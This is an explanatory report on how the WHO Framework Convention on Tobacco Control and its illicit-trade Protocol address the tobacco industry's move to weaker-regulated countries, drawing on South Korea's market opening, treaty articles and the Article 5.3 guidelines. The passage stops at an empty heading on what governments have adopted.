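# The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control as a global answer to industry relocation

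## What does it mean for the tobacco industry to relocate, and why did states want a treaty?

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is an international treaty that aims to reduce tobacco use. Governments that join it must, among other things, restrict cigarette advertising, put health warnings on packs, protect people from second-hand smoke and act against smuggling. The member states of WHO, the United Nations health agency, adopted the treaty in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It was the first treaty negotiated at WHO. Flintoff, Kapa and colleagues (2019) counted 183 members in their late 2024 update of *The global response to the global tobacco epidemic*.

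The treaty responded to a change in where people smoke. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describes how governments, mostly in rich countries, restricted tobacco from the 1960s, and smoking there gradually fell. Meanwhile, the cigarette industry merged into a few giant multinational corporations, which expanded production and sharply raised consumption in developing countries and Eastern Europe. If the restrictions caused this expansion, rich countries were in part exporting their problem, but that link is harder to establish than the timing suggests. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same question of whether strict rules in some countries might only send the risky work to others.

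### Sales, production and political effort

The tobacco industry can relocate its sales, its production or its lobbying. Sales move when a company seeks new smokers in another country. Production moves when farmers elsewhere grow the leaf or factories elsewhere make the cigarettes. Lobbying moves when a company turns to governments that are still undecided about tobacco policy. These shifts can happen separately. A company can win a new market with exports and build nothing there, or buy leaf in a country where it sells few cigarettes.

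Researchers have not always separated the different kinds of relocation. In *Tobacco industry globalization and global health governance*, Lee, Eckhardt and Holden (2016) reviewed 76 public health papers on the industry's globalization. Of these, 44 associated globalization with influence on policy, 30 with marketing in emerging markets, and 25 with market access and growth (some papers were counted more than once). Most did not explicitly define globalization, and the reviewers concluded that the literature did not measure it in any meaningful way. The companies' moves abroad are therefore well documented, but there is much less documentation of which activities moved, to what extent, or why.

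*Relocation* is the movement of a restricted activity (selling, making, developing or lobbying) to a place with weaker rules. *Displacement of harm* is a rise in harm in one place because of a restriction in another. Relocation need not cause displacement. For example, if a foreign brand only takes customers from a local brand, the number of smokers stays the same. The *leakage rate* measures displacement as the harm that a restriction adds elsewhere divided by the harm that it prevents at home.

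In an invented example, a country bans cigarette advertising and prevents 10,000 deaths. The companies spend the money in a neighbouring country instead, and deaths there rise by 4,000. If the ban caused the whole rise, the leakage rate is 4,000 / 10,000, or 40%, and the ban still saves 6,000 lives on balance. The ban would cause more deaths than it prevented only if the rate were above 100%. But perhaps the companies would have entered the neighbouring country anyway, because incomes there were growing. If 3,000 of the 4,000 deaths would have occurred without the ban, only the other 1,000 count, and the leakage rate drops to 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many deaths would have occurred without the ban, which nobody can observe.

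### Why companies went abroad

Transnational tobacco companies, which make and sell cigarettes in many countries, entered Latin America in the 1960s, the newly industrializing economies of Asia in the 1980s, and Africa, China and Eastern Europe in the 1990s, according to Taylor and Bettcher's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000).

The causes are more mixed. *The strategic targeting of females by transnational tobacco companies in South Korea* (Lee, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) attributes the search for new markets to one of them, falling sales in North America and Europe since the 1970s. It also lists weaker tobacco regulation among the attractions of Asia, along with faster population growth and lower awareness of the health risks. This is relocation in the strict sense, or close to it.

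Trade policy was another cause, and it had little to do with smoking rules in rich countries. Taylor and Bettcher point to the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1994 and created the World Trade Organization. The round lowered barriers to the tobacco trade and for the first time covered unmanufactured tobacco. They cite a statistical study in which lower trade barriers had a large effect on cigarette consumption in low-income countries and a small one in middle-income countries. Eastern Europe's markets opened because the Cold War ended. Companies would surely have entered these markets even if no rich country had restricted cigarette advertising, so the growth of smoking there cannot simply be counted as leakage.

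### South Korea

South Korea had one of the most closed tobacco markets in the world. A state monopoly made and sold the cigarettes, the government banned imports, and possessing foreign tobacco was for a time a crime. *KT&G* (Lee, Gong and colleagues, 2017), a history of that monopoly, describes how the market opened. In 1981 three American cigarette makers formed an export association, which lobbied the US Trade Representative, the chief American trade negotiator, to press Asian governments. South Korea relaxed the import ban in 1986 but confined foreign brands to 500 outlets, and they stayed at about 1% of the market. The companies then persuaded the Trade Representative to threaten sanctions. In May 1988 South Korea gave way and removed all import and distribution restrictions on foreign cigarettes.

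The transnational companies' share of the market rose from 2.9% in 1988 to 41.7% in 2009, according to the 2016 review by Lee and colleagues. The starting figure is uncertain, because the history of the monopoly gives 2.9% for 1990 and the 2009 study of marketing to women gives 0.1% for 1988. On any of these figures, foreign companies went from almost nothing to about two-fifths of a large market in roughly twenty years.

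Sales and political effort both moved, though much of the lobbying took place in Washington. Market share measures whose cigarettes people smoke, not how many people smoke, so it doesn't show whether harm moved too. Smoking among Korean men fell from 79.3% in 1980 to 40.4% in 2008, while the foreign share of the market was rising. Among women aged 17 to 19, smoking rose from 1.6% in 1988 to 13% a decade later, as Lee and colleagues report in the study of marketing to women. The government had banned tobacco marketing aimed at women and children in 1989, but companies worked around the ban, for instance by promoting slim cigarettes in coffee shops popular with young women. The figures for women are rough because many did not admit to smoking, but the companies' internal documents clearly show that they wanted to sell to this group.

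The former monopoly's later expansion abroad is closer to textbook relocation. Now a private company called KT&G, it faced foreign competitors and, from the mid-2000s, a home market that shrank as tobacco control became stricter. Exports of its leading brand rose from 6 million cigarettes in 2001 to 20 billion by 2011, the year the company paid US$133 million for a 60% stake in an Indonesian producer. Lee and colleagues, in their history of the company, list the FCTC among the causes of falling demand at home. Both sales and production moved abroad, partly because of tobacco control. Competition was an earlier reason, since exports were already growing before the treaty took effect.

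### Lobbying, and the threat to leave

The American campaign for access to South Korea was an exercise of what political scientists call agency power, which a company has when it gets results by acting, for example by lobbying, joining industry bodies, hiring consultants or going to court. A company has structural power when it gets results without doing any of these things, because governments want the jobs and tax revenue that investment brings. A finance minister who knows that a cigarette maker could put its next factory across the border may drop a tax increase before the company has lobbied against it. Lee and colleagues, who take the distinction from work on corporations and social policy, add that globalization tends to increase structural power because it makes capital easier to move, and so easier for a country to lose.

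The possibility of relocation can weaken a law even if no factory ever moves, so a count of relocated factories would miss this effect. Research on it is thin, since 72 of the 76 papers in the 2016 review deal with agency power. One likely reason is that American lawsuits and whistleblowers made public millions of internal industry documents that record what companies did, while a government's unspoken worries are not documented in this way.

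Structural power also has limits in this industry because state-owned enterprises still accounted for about 40% of world tobacco production when the review appeared, and a state monopoly can hardly threaten to leave its own country. The state that owns it has a different reason to regulate tobacco lightly, which is the income it earns.

### From an academic proposal to a treaty

For a long time, few people outside rich countries thought smoking called for international action. When European and North American experts brought it before WHO in the 1970s, some delegates from developing countries objected that the organization had more important work, such as malaria eradication and family planning (Reubi and Berridge, 2016, *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*). The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, meanwhile, treated tobacco as a commodity that benefited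 developing economies (Mamudu, Cairney and Studlar, 2015, *Global Public Policy*).

The idea of a treaty came from two American lawyers, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor. WHO's constitution had always allowed its member states to make treaties, but they had never used the power. According to Roemer, Taylor and Lariviere (2005), in *Origins of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control*, the plan dates from 1993. Roemer and Taylor formally proposed it to WHO in 1995, setting out several options and recommending a framework convention with protocols. Some WHO officials resisted, but in 1996 the World Health Assembly, made up of all WHO's member states, voted to develop such a convention.

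A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves the details for later. A protocol is a separate, more detailed treaty attached to it, which binds only the states that also join the protocol. The model came from environmental law. In the 1980s states agreed first on the general obligations of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and then on the specific ones of the Montreal Protocol. World consumption of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996, a drop that Taylor and Bettcher credit in part to these agreements. According to Burci, the design also offered a compromise for tobacco, because it allowed a binding treaty without immediately imposing strict obligations, which states with large tobacco interests would almost certainly have rejected.

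The plan became a negotiation under Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, who made tobacco one of WHO's main priorities as Director-General. Reubi and Berridge give two reasons for her choice: successful lawsuits against the industry in the United States and new estimates of worldwide deaths from smoking. In 1999 the World Bank, which had once counted tobacco as an asset, published a report on the economics of tobacco control, *Curbing the Epidemic*. Its economists found that several measures would reduce smoking at low cost and that higher tobacco taxes would also raise government revenue. This somewhat weakened the fear that tobacco control would hurt public finances. In May that year the Assembly opened the way to negotiations, and delegates from a record 50 countries spoke to pledge support.

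A working group did preparatory work first, partly because many delegates came from health ministries and had never negotiated a treaty. The negotiating body then met six times between October 2000 and February 2003, with about 170 states taking part. Burci reports that the first four sessions produced a long draft with almost no agreed provisions. Health officials were unwilling to weaken what they considered essential, other delegations exploited this to propose weak alternatives, and regional blocs left themselves little room to compromise. The talks nearly failed, but a single text from the chairman saved them at the fifth session. Among the concessions, negotiators dropped a total ban on tobacco advertising as an obligation for all states. The United States wanted states to be able to file reservations exempting themselves from particular provisions, but did not get this.

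The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, after 40 states had ratified it. A state (or the European Union) that ratifies becomes a party and must perform the treaty's obligations in good faith. Six countries had signed but not ratified by late 2024, so they were not parties and had only a much weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The parties make decisions at the Conference of the Parties (COP), which can adopt protocols and non-binding guidelines. Despite early hopes for several protocols, the COP had adopted only one by 2020, against illicit trade.

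### Could countries have managed alone?

Brundtland argued that "the actions of individual countries can be ineffectual" because trade, marketing and information had become global. Taylor and Bettcher made the full argument shortly before negotiations began. Tobacco was then killing about four million people a year, and they cited a projection of 8.4 million by 2020, with 70% of the deaths in developing countries. A handful of corporations planned their markets globally, and trade agreements limited what a government could do at its border. Smugglers handled an estimated 355 billion cigarettes a year, a third of all exports, undercutting any country that raised its taxes. Advertising arrived through satellite television and the sponsorship of international sport. Taylor and Bettcher argued that these forces could overwhelm even the best national programme and that, without a world government,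 states would have to deal with them by agreement.

Taylor had conceived the treaty and Bettcher worked at WHO, so their argument was advocacy as well as analysis. The facts about smuggling and cross-border advertising support it, but the remedy doesn't fully match the problem, because a parliament can adopt most of the planned measures by itself. The working group had already agreed in October 1999 that the treaty should concentrate on reducing demand through taxes, advertising limits, warning labels, clean indoor air and help for smokers who want to quit. Smuggling was the only key supply-side issue it singled out for common action.

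Thomas Bollyky and David Fidler argued in a 2015 article, which Lee and colleagues quote in their review, that the treaty contains no obligations on legal trade and investment or on help for developing countries, and that its binding provisions concern domestic measures that "did not require a treaty for countries to implement". Burci concedes much of this, calling most of the measures "essentially domestic", but gives two reasons why states still wanted a treaty. An internationally agreed standard is harder for the industry to weaken by bargaining with any one government, and a health minister who can point to an international obligation is more likely to get money and support from the rest of the government.

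These are good reasons, but they concern politics inside countries and are not the reasons Taylor and Bettcher give. South Korea only partly fits their argument. It could not resist the threat of American sanctions alone, as they would expect. But the import ban it gave up had protected a state monopoly whose customers included most of the country's men, and a treaty without obligations on legal trade would not have shielded the country from that threat.

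Domestic rules can still affect relocation if enough countries share them. A company gains from moving to weaker rules only while the rules differ, and a government whose neighbours have the same law has less reason to fear that a company will leave. This argument makes the treaty's domestic focus much less of a defect than Bollyky and Fidler suppose, but it depends on the countries to which the industry is moving adopting and enforcing the common rules.

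## Which of the treaty's rules act on tobacco that crosses borders?

Most of the FCTC's rules apply inside each party's own borders, so they affect relocation only indirectly, by leaving companies fewer places with weaker rules. A smaller group of articles covers what crosses borders, such as broadcasts and smuggled cigarettes, and the treaty's only protocol covers smuggling in much more detail. Parties have a duty to do what an article says they "shall" do, but they keep much of their freedom if it says they "should" do it or "shall" do it "as appropriate".

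### The common rules

According to Burci, the early decision to concentrate on demand eased the worries of developing countries that grow tobacco. The table lists the main common measures, based on the treaty text annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 2 June 2004*, which approved the treaty for the European Community.

| Article | Duty of each party | Strength of the wording |
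|---|---|---|
| 6, tax | Use taxes and prices to reduce smoking | Weak. A party "should" adopt measures "as appropriate" and keeps its sovereign right to set taxes. It must only report its tax rates. |
| 8, smoke-free places | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Firm within existing national jurisdiction, but without a deadline. |
| 9, contents | Test and regulate what cigarettes contain and emit | Soft. The duty applies only "where approved by competent national authorities". |
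| 11, packs | Require warnings on at least 30% of the main panels and prohibit misleading terms | Firm, with a three-year deadline, but "in accordance with its national law". |
| 13, advertising | Ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship | Firm, with a five-year deadline. A party whose constitution rules out a full ban must restrict advertising instead. |
| 14, quitting | Promote quitting and treatment | Firm in general terms. A party need only "endeavour" to take the specific steps. |
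| 16, minors | Prohibit sales to minors | Firm, though national law can set the age. |

The article on tax has the weakest wording, although the parties recognise there that tax is an effective way to reduce smoking. Burci calls the article "largely hortatory", meaning that it urges more than it obliges. This is a serious gap in the treaty's response to relocation, because low prices help companies recruit smokers in poorer countries and a large tax difference between neighbouring countries makes smuggling profitable.

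The phrase "in accordance with its national law" can simply mean that a country chooses its own legal form, such as a statute or a ministerial order, but a reluctant government may read it as permission to do no more than its existing law allows. The first reading fits Article 11 better, since the article's minimum warning size and deadline would otherwise have little point. Under the general law of treaties, a state also cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The constitutional exception in Article 13, by contrast, openly allows a weaker measure.

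Countries can fully comply with the treaty and still have different rules. Article 2 encourages parties to adopt stricter measures, so the treaty sets a minimum but no maximum. For example, one party can require warnings that cover 90% of a pack while another requires only 30%. Each country's deadlines also run from the date the treaty took effect there, so a late joiner can lawfully permit advertising for years after its neighbours have banned it. The COP has tried to narrow these differences by adopting guidelines, eight of them according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American advocacy group. The guidelines are not binding, but Burci considers them particularly authoritative because the parties themselves agreed on them as guidance on what the treaty means.

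### Advertising, farming, liability and money

Article 13 contains the treaty's clearest rule on a cross-border activity: a party's advertising ban must also cover advertising that originates in its territory and reaches people elsewhere. A country therefore cannot ban cigarette commercials at home and let its television stations broadcast them to a neighbour. The duty is "subject to the legal environment and technical means available", which weakens it, especially for online advertising. A party that bans a form of advertising at home also has the right to ban the same form when it arrives from abroad, with the same penalties.

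This rule depends on where the advertisement originates, not where the company is based. If a cigarette maker's head office in one country pays a subsidiary in another to put up posters there, then on the plainest reading the posters originate in the second country and the first has no duty to stop them. Article 13 also obliges the parties to consider a protocol on cross-border advertising, but they have never adopted one. New products have made agreement harder. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that the COP session of November 2025 made no major progress on the marketing and cross-border trade of e-cigarettes and flavoured tobacco. He attributes this to stand-offs between governments as well as to the industry.

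The articles on farming are much weaker. Article 17 obliges parties to promote, "as appropriate", economically viable alternatives for tobacco growers and workers. Article 18 obliges them to have "due regard" to the environment and people's health in tobacco growing and processing. Neither limits cultivation, so leaf production can move from one party to another without breaching the treaty. Burci reports that during the negotiations, tobacco-growing developing countries demanded guaranteed financial support as a condition for joining, but rich countries would not commit to what might become farm subsidies.

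Article 19, on liability, could in principle have applied to companies that moved their sales abroad. If smokers in a poor country could sue a parent company in its home courts, moving sales to that country would not reduce the company's legal risk. Burci traces the article to successful lawsuits in the United States and an early hope of reproducing them internationally. The final text only obliges parties to "consider" legislation, to exchange information and to help one another in legal proceedings "as appropriate and mutually agreed". It preserves existing access to foreign courts but creates no new right to sue. *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability*, from PAHO (WHO's regional office for the Americas), reports that the COP returned to both subjects in November 2025. Sassmannshausen describes the results as calls for stronger action.

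Articles 22 and 26 cover expertise and money, which affect relocation because a government without inspectors or lawyers cannot enforce the common rules it has ratified. The parties must cooperate to strengthen one another's capacity and to transfer expertise "as mutually agreed". Each must also fund its own programme, but in accordance with its own plans and priorities. Rich parties must promote the use of aid channels, as appropriate, and encourage development institutions to help, but they owe poor parties no fixed sum. The text also mentions a voluntary global fund, but only as something the COP might consider.

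### Smuggling and the Protocol

Smuggling lets cigarettes enter a market without the taxes and warnings that apply there. A manufacturer can profit from it without smuggling anything itself, by shipping more cigarettes to a country than people there will smoke and leaving others to carry the surplus across the border. Article 15 requires parties to mark packs so that officials can determine their origin and where they may legally be sold, to monitor cross-border trade and to penalise illicit trade. These duties are mostly firm, but a party need only "consider" a tracking system and "endeavour" to license producers. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products later made both obligatory.

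The WHO FCTC's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2012) took almost four years to negotiate. According to Burci, one difficulty was designing supply chain controls that did not depend on cooperation with the industry. The parties adopted the Protocol in Seoul in November 2012, and it entered into force in September 2018.

Each party must prohibit people from making, importing or exporting tobacco products, or the machines that make them, without a licence or an equivalent system of state control. Applicants must disclose where the factory is, how much it can produce, which bank accounts the business will use and where it intends to sell. The licensing authority can then compare the planned output with reasonably expected demand in the intended market.

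The manufacturer must investigate the buyer, including whether the buyer has a licence. It must keep checking that orders match demand in the buyer's market, and report any evidence that the buyer is breaking the rules. Where appropriate, governments must require licence holders to supply only as much as the intended market demands. Payments must come through banks in that market, in the same currency and amount as the invoice, which makes it harder to lie about where the tobacco is going.

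Each pack carries a unique code that nobody can remove. The code lets officials find out when, where and on which machine the cigarettes were made, who the first independent buyer was, and which market and shipping route the manufacturer intended. If police abroad seize the pack, their government can send a query through a central information point at the treaty's secretariat and learn where the pack left its legal route. A party has five years after joining to introduce codes on cigarettes and ten years for other tobacco products. Governments may charge the industry for the system but, in keeping with Article 5.3, may not delegate their own tasks to the industry.

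The shipment may pass through a free zone, an area treated as outside a country's customs territory for duties and taxes. Smugglers have used these zones to make and move cigarettes. Within three years of joining the Protocol, a party must effectively control tobacco manufacturing and transactions in its free zones. It must also ban mixing tobacco with other goods in containers leaving the zones. Governments must impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions on companies and individuals that break the Protocol's rules, and must help one another investigate.

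The Protocol's rule that supply must match demand comes closest to a limit on exports. But the permitted supply rises with demand in the destination country, so a company that persuades more people there to smoke can lawfully send them more cigarettes. The Protocol therefore restricts surplus shipments but not the growth of a legal market.

Only FCTC parties can join the Protocol, and about 40% of them have. The official record, the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, listed 72 parties in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* adds Albania, which joined that month, making 73. China, the world's largest cigarette producer, signed in January 2013 but has not ratified. South Korea, which hosted the meeting that adopted the Protocol, has not ratified it either.

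Many parties have also not put the rules into practice. WHO FCTC's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) summarises answers from 46 of the 69 parties that had to report that year. Of these 46 parties, 80% required a licence to manufacture cigarettes and 89% a licence to import them. But only 41% required companies to check their sales against market demand, and 33% required licence holders to keep supply within it. Half of the parties with free zones allowed tobacco manufacturing and trade there. Only 22% of the reporting parties had given another FCTC party legal assistance with investigations, prosecutions or court proceedings. The answers are self-reported, and the 23 parties that did not report have probably done less.

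Exports seem to get less attention than imports. Among the parties that marked cigarette packs, 81% marked imported packs, but only 56%, or about 18 countries, marked packs for export. Some of the others may export no cigarettes, but the gap is what one would expect if governments acted mainly to protect their own revenue, because a country loses tax on cigarettes smuggled in and little on those that end up elsewhere. A treaty against relocation needs to give exports priority over imports.

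The central information point has barely begun to work. An interim version has run since September 2023, according to WHO FCTC's *Global information-sharing focal point* (2024). WHO FCTC (2025) acknowledged that there were no figures on its use because parties were still appointing its administrators.

Representatives of 60 parties met in Geneva on 24–26 November 2025. The decision *Assistance and cooperation* (WHO FCTC, 2025) created a working group on how to investigate and prosecute offences together. A second working group, under *Evidence-based research (Article 6.5 of the Protocol)* (WHO FCTC, 2025), will examine controls on key inputs, the materials essential to making cigarettes. Filter fibre is a plausible candidate. If only a few firms make such an input, governments could monitor those firms more easily than every factory and smuggling route. The parties also commissioned a survey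 of existing data on seizures, according to a press release in LSW Life Science World, *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation to tackle illicit tobacco* (2025).

These decisions mainly arranged further study, and both groups will report to the next meeting, in Yerevan in 2027. Before the Geneva meeting, GATC, an alliance of tobacco control campaigners, had complained in *MOP4 at a glance* (2025) that the agenda contained few detailed actions although implementation was low. It also pointed out that 17 parties were behind with their payments in April 2025.

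### What the treaty leaves out

The FCTC does not ban legal tobacco exports, limit tobacco companies' foreign investments, such as new factories or purchases of competitors, or penalize parties that break its rules. Parties to the Protocol must license exports, but only to keep them out of illicit trade. The FCTC also lets parties trade tobacco with non-parties on the same terms as with each other, whereas the ozone treaty restricts its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls.

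A party may still act alone, because Article 2 permits stricter measures if they are consistent with international law, which includes trade law. Burci reports that many countries wanted the treaty to place health protection clearly above economic interests, but they did not succeed. A government that restricted exports or refused a cigarette maker's investment might therefore have to defend its decision under trade and investment agreements, and no clause in the FCTC settles that conflict in the government's favour.

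Enforcement between governments is weak too. Article 27 requires parties that disagree about the treaty to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. Arbitration is compulsory only for parties that have accepted it in advance, and Burci found that none had by 2020. He thinks the weakness was probably deliberate, because it steers disputes towards the World Trade Organization and investment tribunals, which may be more sympathetic to exporters and investors. The COP reviews each party's mandatory progress reports but has no power under the treaty to punish anyone. The Protocol's sanctions apply to companies and individuals, so they can't be used against a government that fails to act.

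### Rules for a country's own companies

The country where a tobacco company has its headquarters or factories could fill part of this gap by regulating what the company does abroad. The United States has mostly limited its own help to the industry instead. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the Agriculture Department's export service has had no authority since the 1994 fiscal year to spend its annual funds on promoting tobacco. In the 1998 fiscal year, Congress extended this limit to other agencies, including the Trade Representative. The extended clause, known as the Doggett Amendment after its sponsor, forbids these agencies to spend public money on promoting tobacco exports or pressing foreign governments to loosen marketing restrictions. US Congress' *Doggett Amendment* (2014) still allows them to oppose restrictions that do not apply equally to all tobacco of the same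 type. In January 2001, President Clinton's Executive Order 13193 set the same policy for executive agencies generally.

South Korea's case shows why the exception matters. Its old import restrictions applied only to foreign cigarettes, so American negotiators could probably have challenged them even under the amendment. The amendment would have prevented them from challenging the country's 1989 ban on marketing to women and children if that ban treated foreign and Korean cigarettes alike.

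Congress must also renew the amendment in each year's spending laws. A House spending bill omitted it in July 2025, and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Gift to Big Tobacco* condemned the omission. Even when in force, the amendment does not restrain companies that use their own money, so it could do little to stop the industry's shift to Asia and Africa, which a later GAO report also describes.

Doggett also proposed a bill, which never took effect, to regulate the companies themselves. According to the White House Domestic Policy Council's summary, *The International Tobacco Responsibility Act of 1998*, it would have required American companies to print warnings abroad as strict as those at home and to follow American standards on marketing to children wherever they sold tobacco.

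The European Union went further and regulated the exported product. Directive 2001/37/EC limited each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 10 of carbon monoxide and 1 of nicotine. From 2007 at the latest, the limits also applied to cigarettes made in the EU for export. British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco challenged the directive, and the EU Court of Justice upheld it in December 2002. The judges accepted the export limits because cigarettes made for foreign markets could return illegally and undermine the rules inside the EU, a reason that had little to do with smokers abroad. They also confined the directive's ban on words such as "light" and "mild" to packs sold within the EU, so exporters could still use those words elsewhere.

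The health value of the tar limits is doubtful, because machines measure the tar and smokers can inhale more deeply than a machine does. The limits matter more as a precedent, because they show that a government can apply a product standard to everything its factories make, including exports.

Factories outside the EU did not have to follow the standard. Switzerland applied its limits only to cigarettes for its home market. In 2019 the Swiss campaign group Public Eye published laboratory tests showing that Swiss-made cigarettes sold in Morocco generally gave off more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide than those sold in Switzerland. Both countries had signed but not ratified the FCTC. Ratification alone would hardly have changed the result, because the treaty sets no maximum for tar and Article 9 leaves the regulation of contents largely to national authorities.

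### One company, two countries

Suppose country A, a party to the FCTC, passes a law requiring plain cigarette packs with very large warnings. A company based in A expects to lose sales there and moves US$50 million of its marketing budget to country B. It plans television commercials, sponsored concerts, colourful packs and low introductory prices.

If B is a party that complies with the treaty, and joined more than five years ago, the commercials and concerts are illegal there (or restricted, if B's constitution prevents a full ban). The company must print warnings on at least 30% of the main panels and avoid misleading terms. But B need not require plain packs as A does, so the company can put its colours and logo on the rest. It may also be able to keep prices low, because the treaty hardly constrains B's tobacco taxes. Much of the US$50 million has no legal use in B, but the company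 still has more freedom there than in A.

If B is a party that has never passed the advertising ban, B is in breach of the treaty, but the company is not, because the treaty's duties fall on states and the company's commercials are lawful under B's law. A can complain through diplomatic channels, raise the matter at the COP or offer B expertise and money. The treaty gives A no right to impose trade penalties, and A cannot take B to arbitration unless both have accepted that procedure. B's health ministry can cite the breach in arguments within its own government, which may have more effect than anything A says from outside.

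If B is not a party to the treaty, it has no duty to ban the commercials. A's duties are the same whether or not B is a party. A must prevent cigarette advertising that originates in A from reaching B, as far as its law and technical means allow, and it must license the company's exports if it has joined the Protocol. If the company produces and broadcasts its commercials in B, and ships no more cigarettes than people there buy, A has done everything the treaty requires. To stop the campaign, A would need a law like Doggett's failed bill, which the FCTC permits but does not require.

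## How does the treaty keep the industry out of policymaking, and does it work?

A cigarette company has less need to look for a country with weak rules if it can keep the rules weak where it already sells. The FCTC leaves nearly all its measures to national law, so lobbying of national governments helps decide how far the common rules spread and how many places still have weaker ones. To counter this lobbying, Article 5.3 requires parties to "act to protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry when they set and carry out tobacco control policies, though only "in accordance with national law".

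The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the article does not explain what protection requires. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, call the article the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. It targets *industry interference*, meaning attempts by an industry, directly or through others, to weaken, delay or shape the policy that regulates it.

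### Why governments wanted such a rule

Much of the evidence came from the companies' internal documents. An expert committee that examined them found that the industry had spent years trying to subvert "the role of governments and of WHO". The World Health Assembly cited this finding in a 2001 resolution, during the negotiations, and WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* open with it. According to the Graduate Institute's *Tobacco Industry's Bad Manners*, lobbying and corruption meant that negotiators had to include safeguards.

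Research on the documents also suggests why a rule for health ministries alone would fail. A company that meets resistance there moves its lobbying to other ministries in the same country that lack strict rules and whose officials care more about tax revenue, trade or jobs. Political scientists call this venue shopping.

A tobacco company has no seat at the treaty's Conference of the Parties (COP), but a government can appoint someone who works for the company to its national delegation. In 2018 the parties decided that delegates, observers, journalists and members of the public attending must declare any conflicts of interest with the industry. Corporate Accountability (2025), a campaign group, attributes the decision to years of industry infiltration of the meetings.

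### The guidelines of 2008

The COP's guidelines on Article 5.3 group 34 specific recommendations under eight general ones. The guidelines' premise is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health. Governments normally consult the businesses they regulate, partly because a safer product can benefit both sides. But tobacco control policies aim to reduce smoking, which lowers cigarette companies' earnings.

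The guidelines apply to every branch and level of government, down to municipalities, and to anyone who acts on a government's behalf. On the industry side, they cover the industry itself and organisations and individuals that "work to further" its interests. Without this extension, a company could avoid the guidelines by sending a consultant, but the wording leaves unclear who else is covered.

The first recommendation is that governments teach officials and the public how the industry influences policy, including through front groups. Officials should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible, for instance at a hearing or with a published record. Governments should also refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry. A ministry that follows this advice turns down a company's school programme against youth smoking, its voluntary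 marketing code and its draft of a bill, since each could take the place of a law the company would have to obey.

The longest recommendation covers conflicts of interest. Under it, applicants for tobacco control posts should declare any work for the industry, and officials who leave should report plans to join it. Officials should sell their direct interests in tobacco and accept no gifts. Industry employees should not sit on advisory bodies or COP delegations, and governments should ban the industry's political donations or at least require full disclosure.

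Under the guidelines, governments should also make companies report their production, market share, marketing spending and lobbying, and punish false reports. They should refuse the industry's donations and stop companies from publicising their charitable work. The guidelines classify such projects as marketing and public relations because a cigarette maker that pays for a school gains goodwill and often a meeting with a minister.

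### No incentives, and no exception for state companies

The last two recommendations apply most directly to relocation. Under the seventh, governments should not grant tobacco companies incentives, privileges or benefits to set up or run a business, or give them preferential tax exemptions. A government without a state tobacco company should not invest in the industry.

Suppose a company plans a cigarette factory and invites two neighbouring governments to compete for it. If both follow the guidelines, neither can offer a tax holiday or free land, and the company loses some of the structural power it gets from being able to go elsewhere. If only one follows them, the factory may go to the other. A government has less to lose by refusing incentives when its neighbours refuse too, which is a good reason for an international standard.

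Companies can still move for ordinary advantages such as low wages or nearby tobacco leaf. The guidelines' wording is also unclear about general schemes, such as a tax break that a free zone gives to every exporter. The tax break benefits tobacco companies without giving them preferential treatment. A finance ministry could defend it by citing the parties' sovereign right to set their own economic and tax policies, which the guidelines expressly preserve.

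The eighth recommendation is to treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. Officials who make tobacco policy should not manage the company, and its representatives should not serve on COP delegations. A state company may not need lobbyists if its managers work in the same ministry as the people who set cigarette taxes (China's is the largest example). If the company expands abroad, its government also has a financial reason to oppose tobacco control in other countries. Equal treatment limits the company's privileges, but the state still earns money from its sales.

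Few governments seem to have put these two recommendations into law, although they would do the most against relocation. Global Tobacco Index's *WHO FCTC Implementation of Article 5.3* lists laws, codes and official guidance from 32 countries and territories, sorted by recommendation. Only one entry, Botswana's Tobacco Control Act of 2021, appears under preferential treatment, and none specifically under state-owned companies. The list may be incomplete, and its Philippine entry covers the guidelines in general.

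### How far the guidelines bind

The Article 5.3 guidelines list what parties "should" do, and the COP encouraged parties to follow them "to the extent possible" under national law. They are not part of the treaty text, so a government that ignores one recommendation does not break the treaty by that alone. But Article 5.3 itself is binding, and the COP wrote the guidelines to help parties comply with it. Other parties can expect a government to take the guidelines into account and, if it departs from them, to explain how else it protects its policies.

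The Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch group, began legal proceedings on the ground that the Dutch state routinely ignored Article 5.3. The government said that it acted "within the spirit" of the guidelines. In one area, the guidelines' advice has become treaty law. Under the Protocol against illicit trade, which binds only its parties, the authorities that run the tracking system must limit their contacts with the industry to what is strictly necessary, according to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*.

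### What governments have adopted

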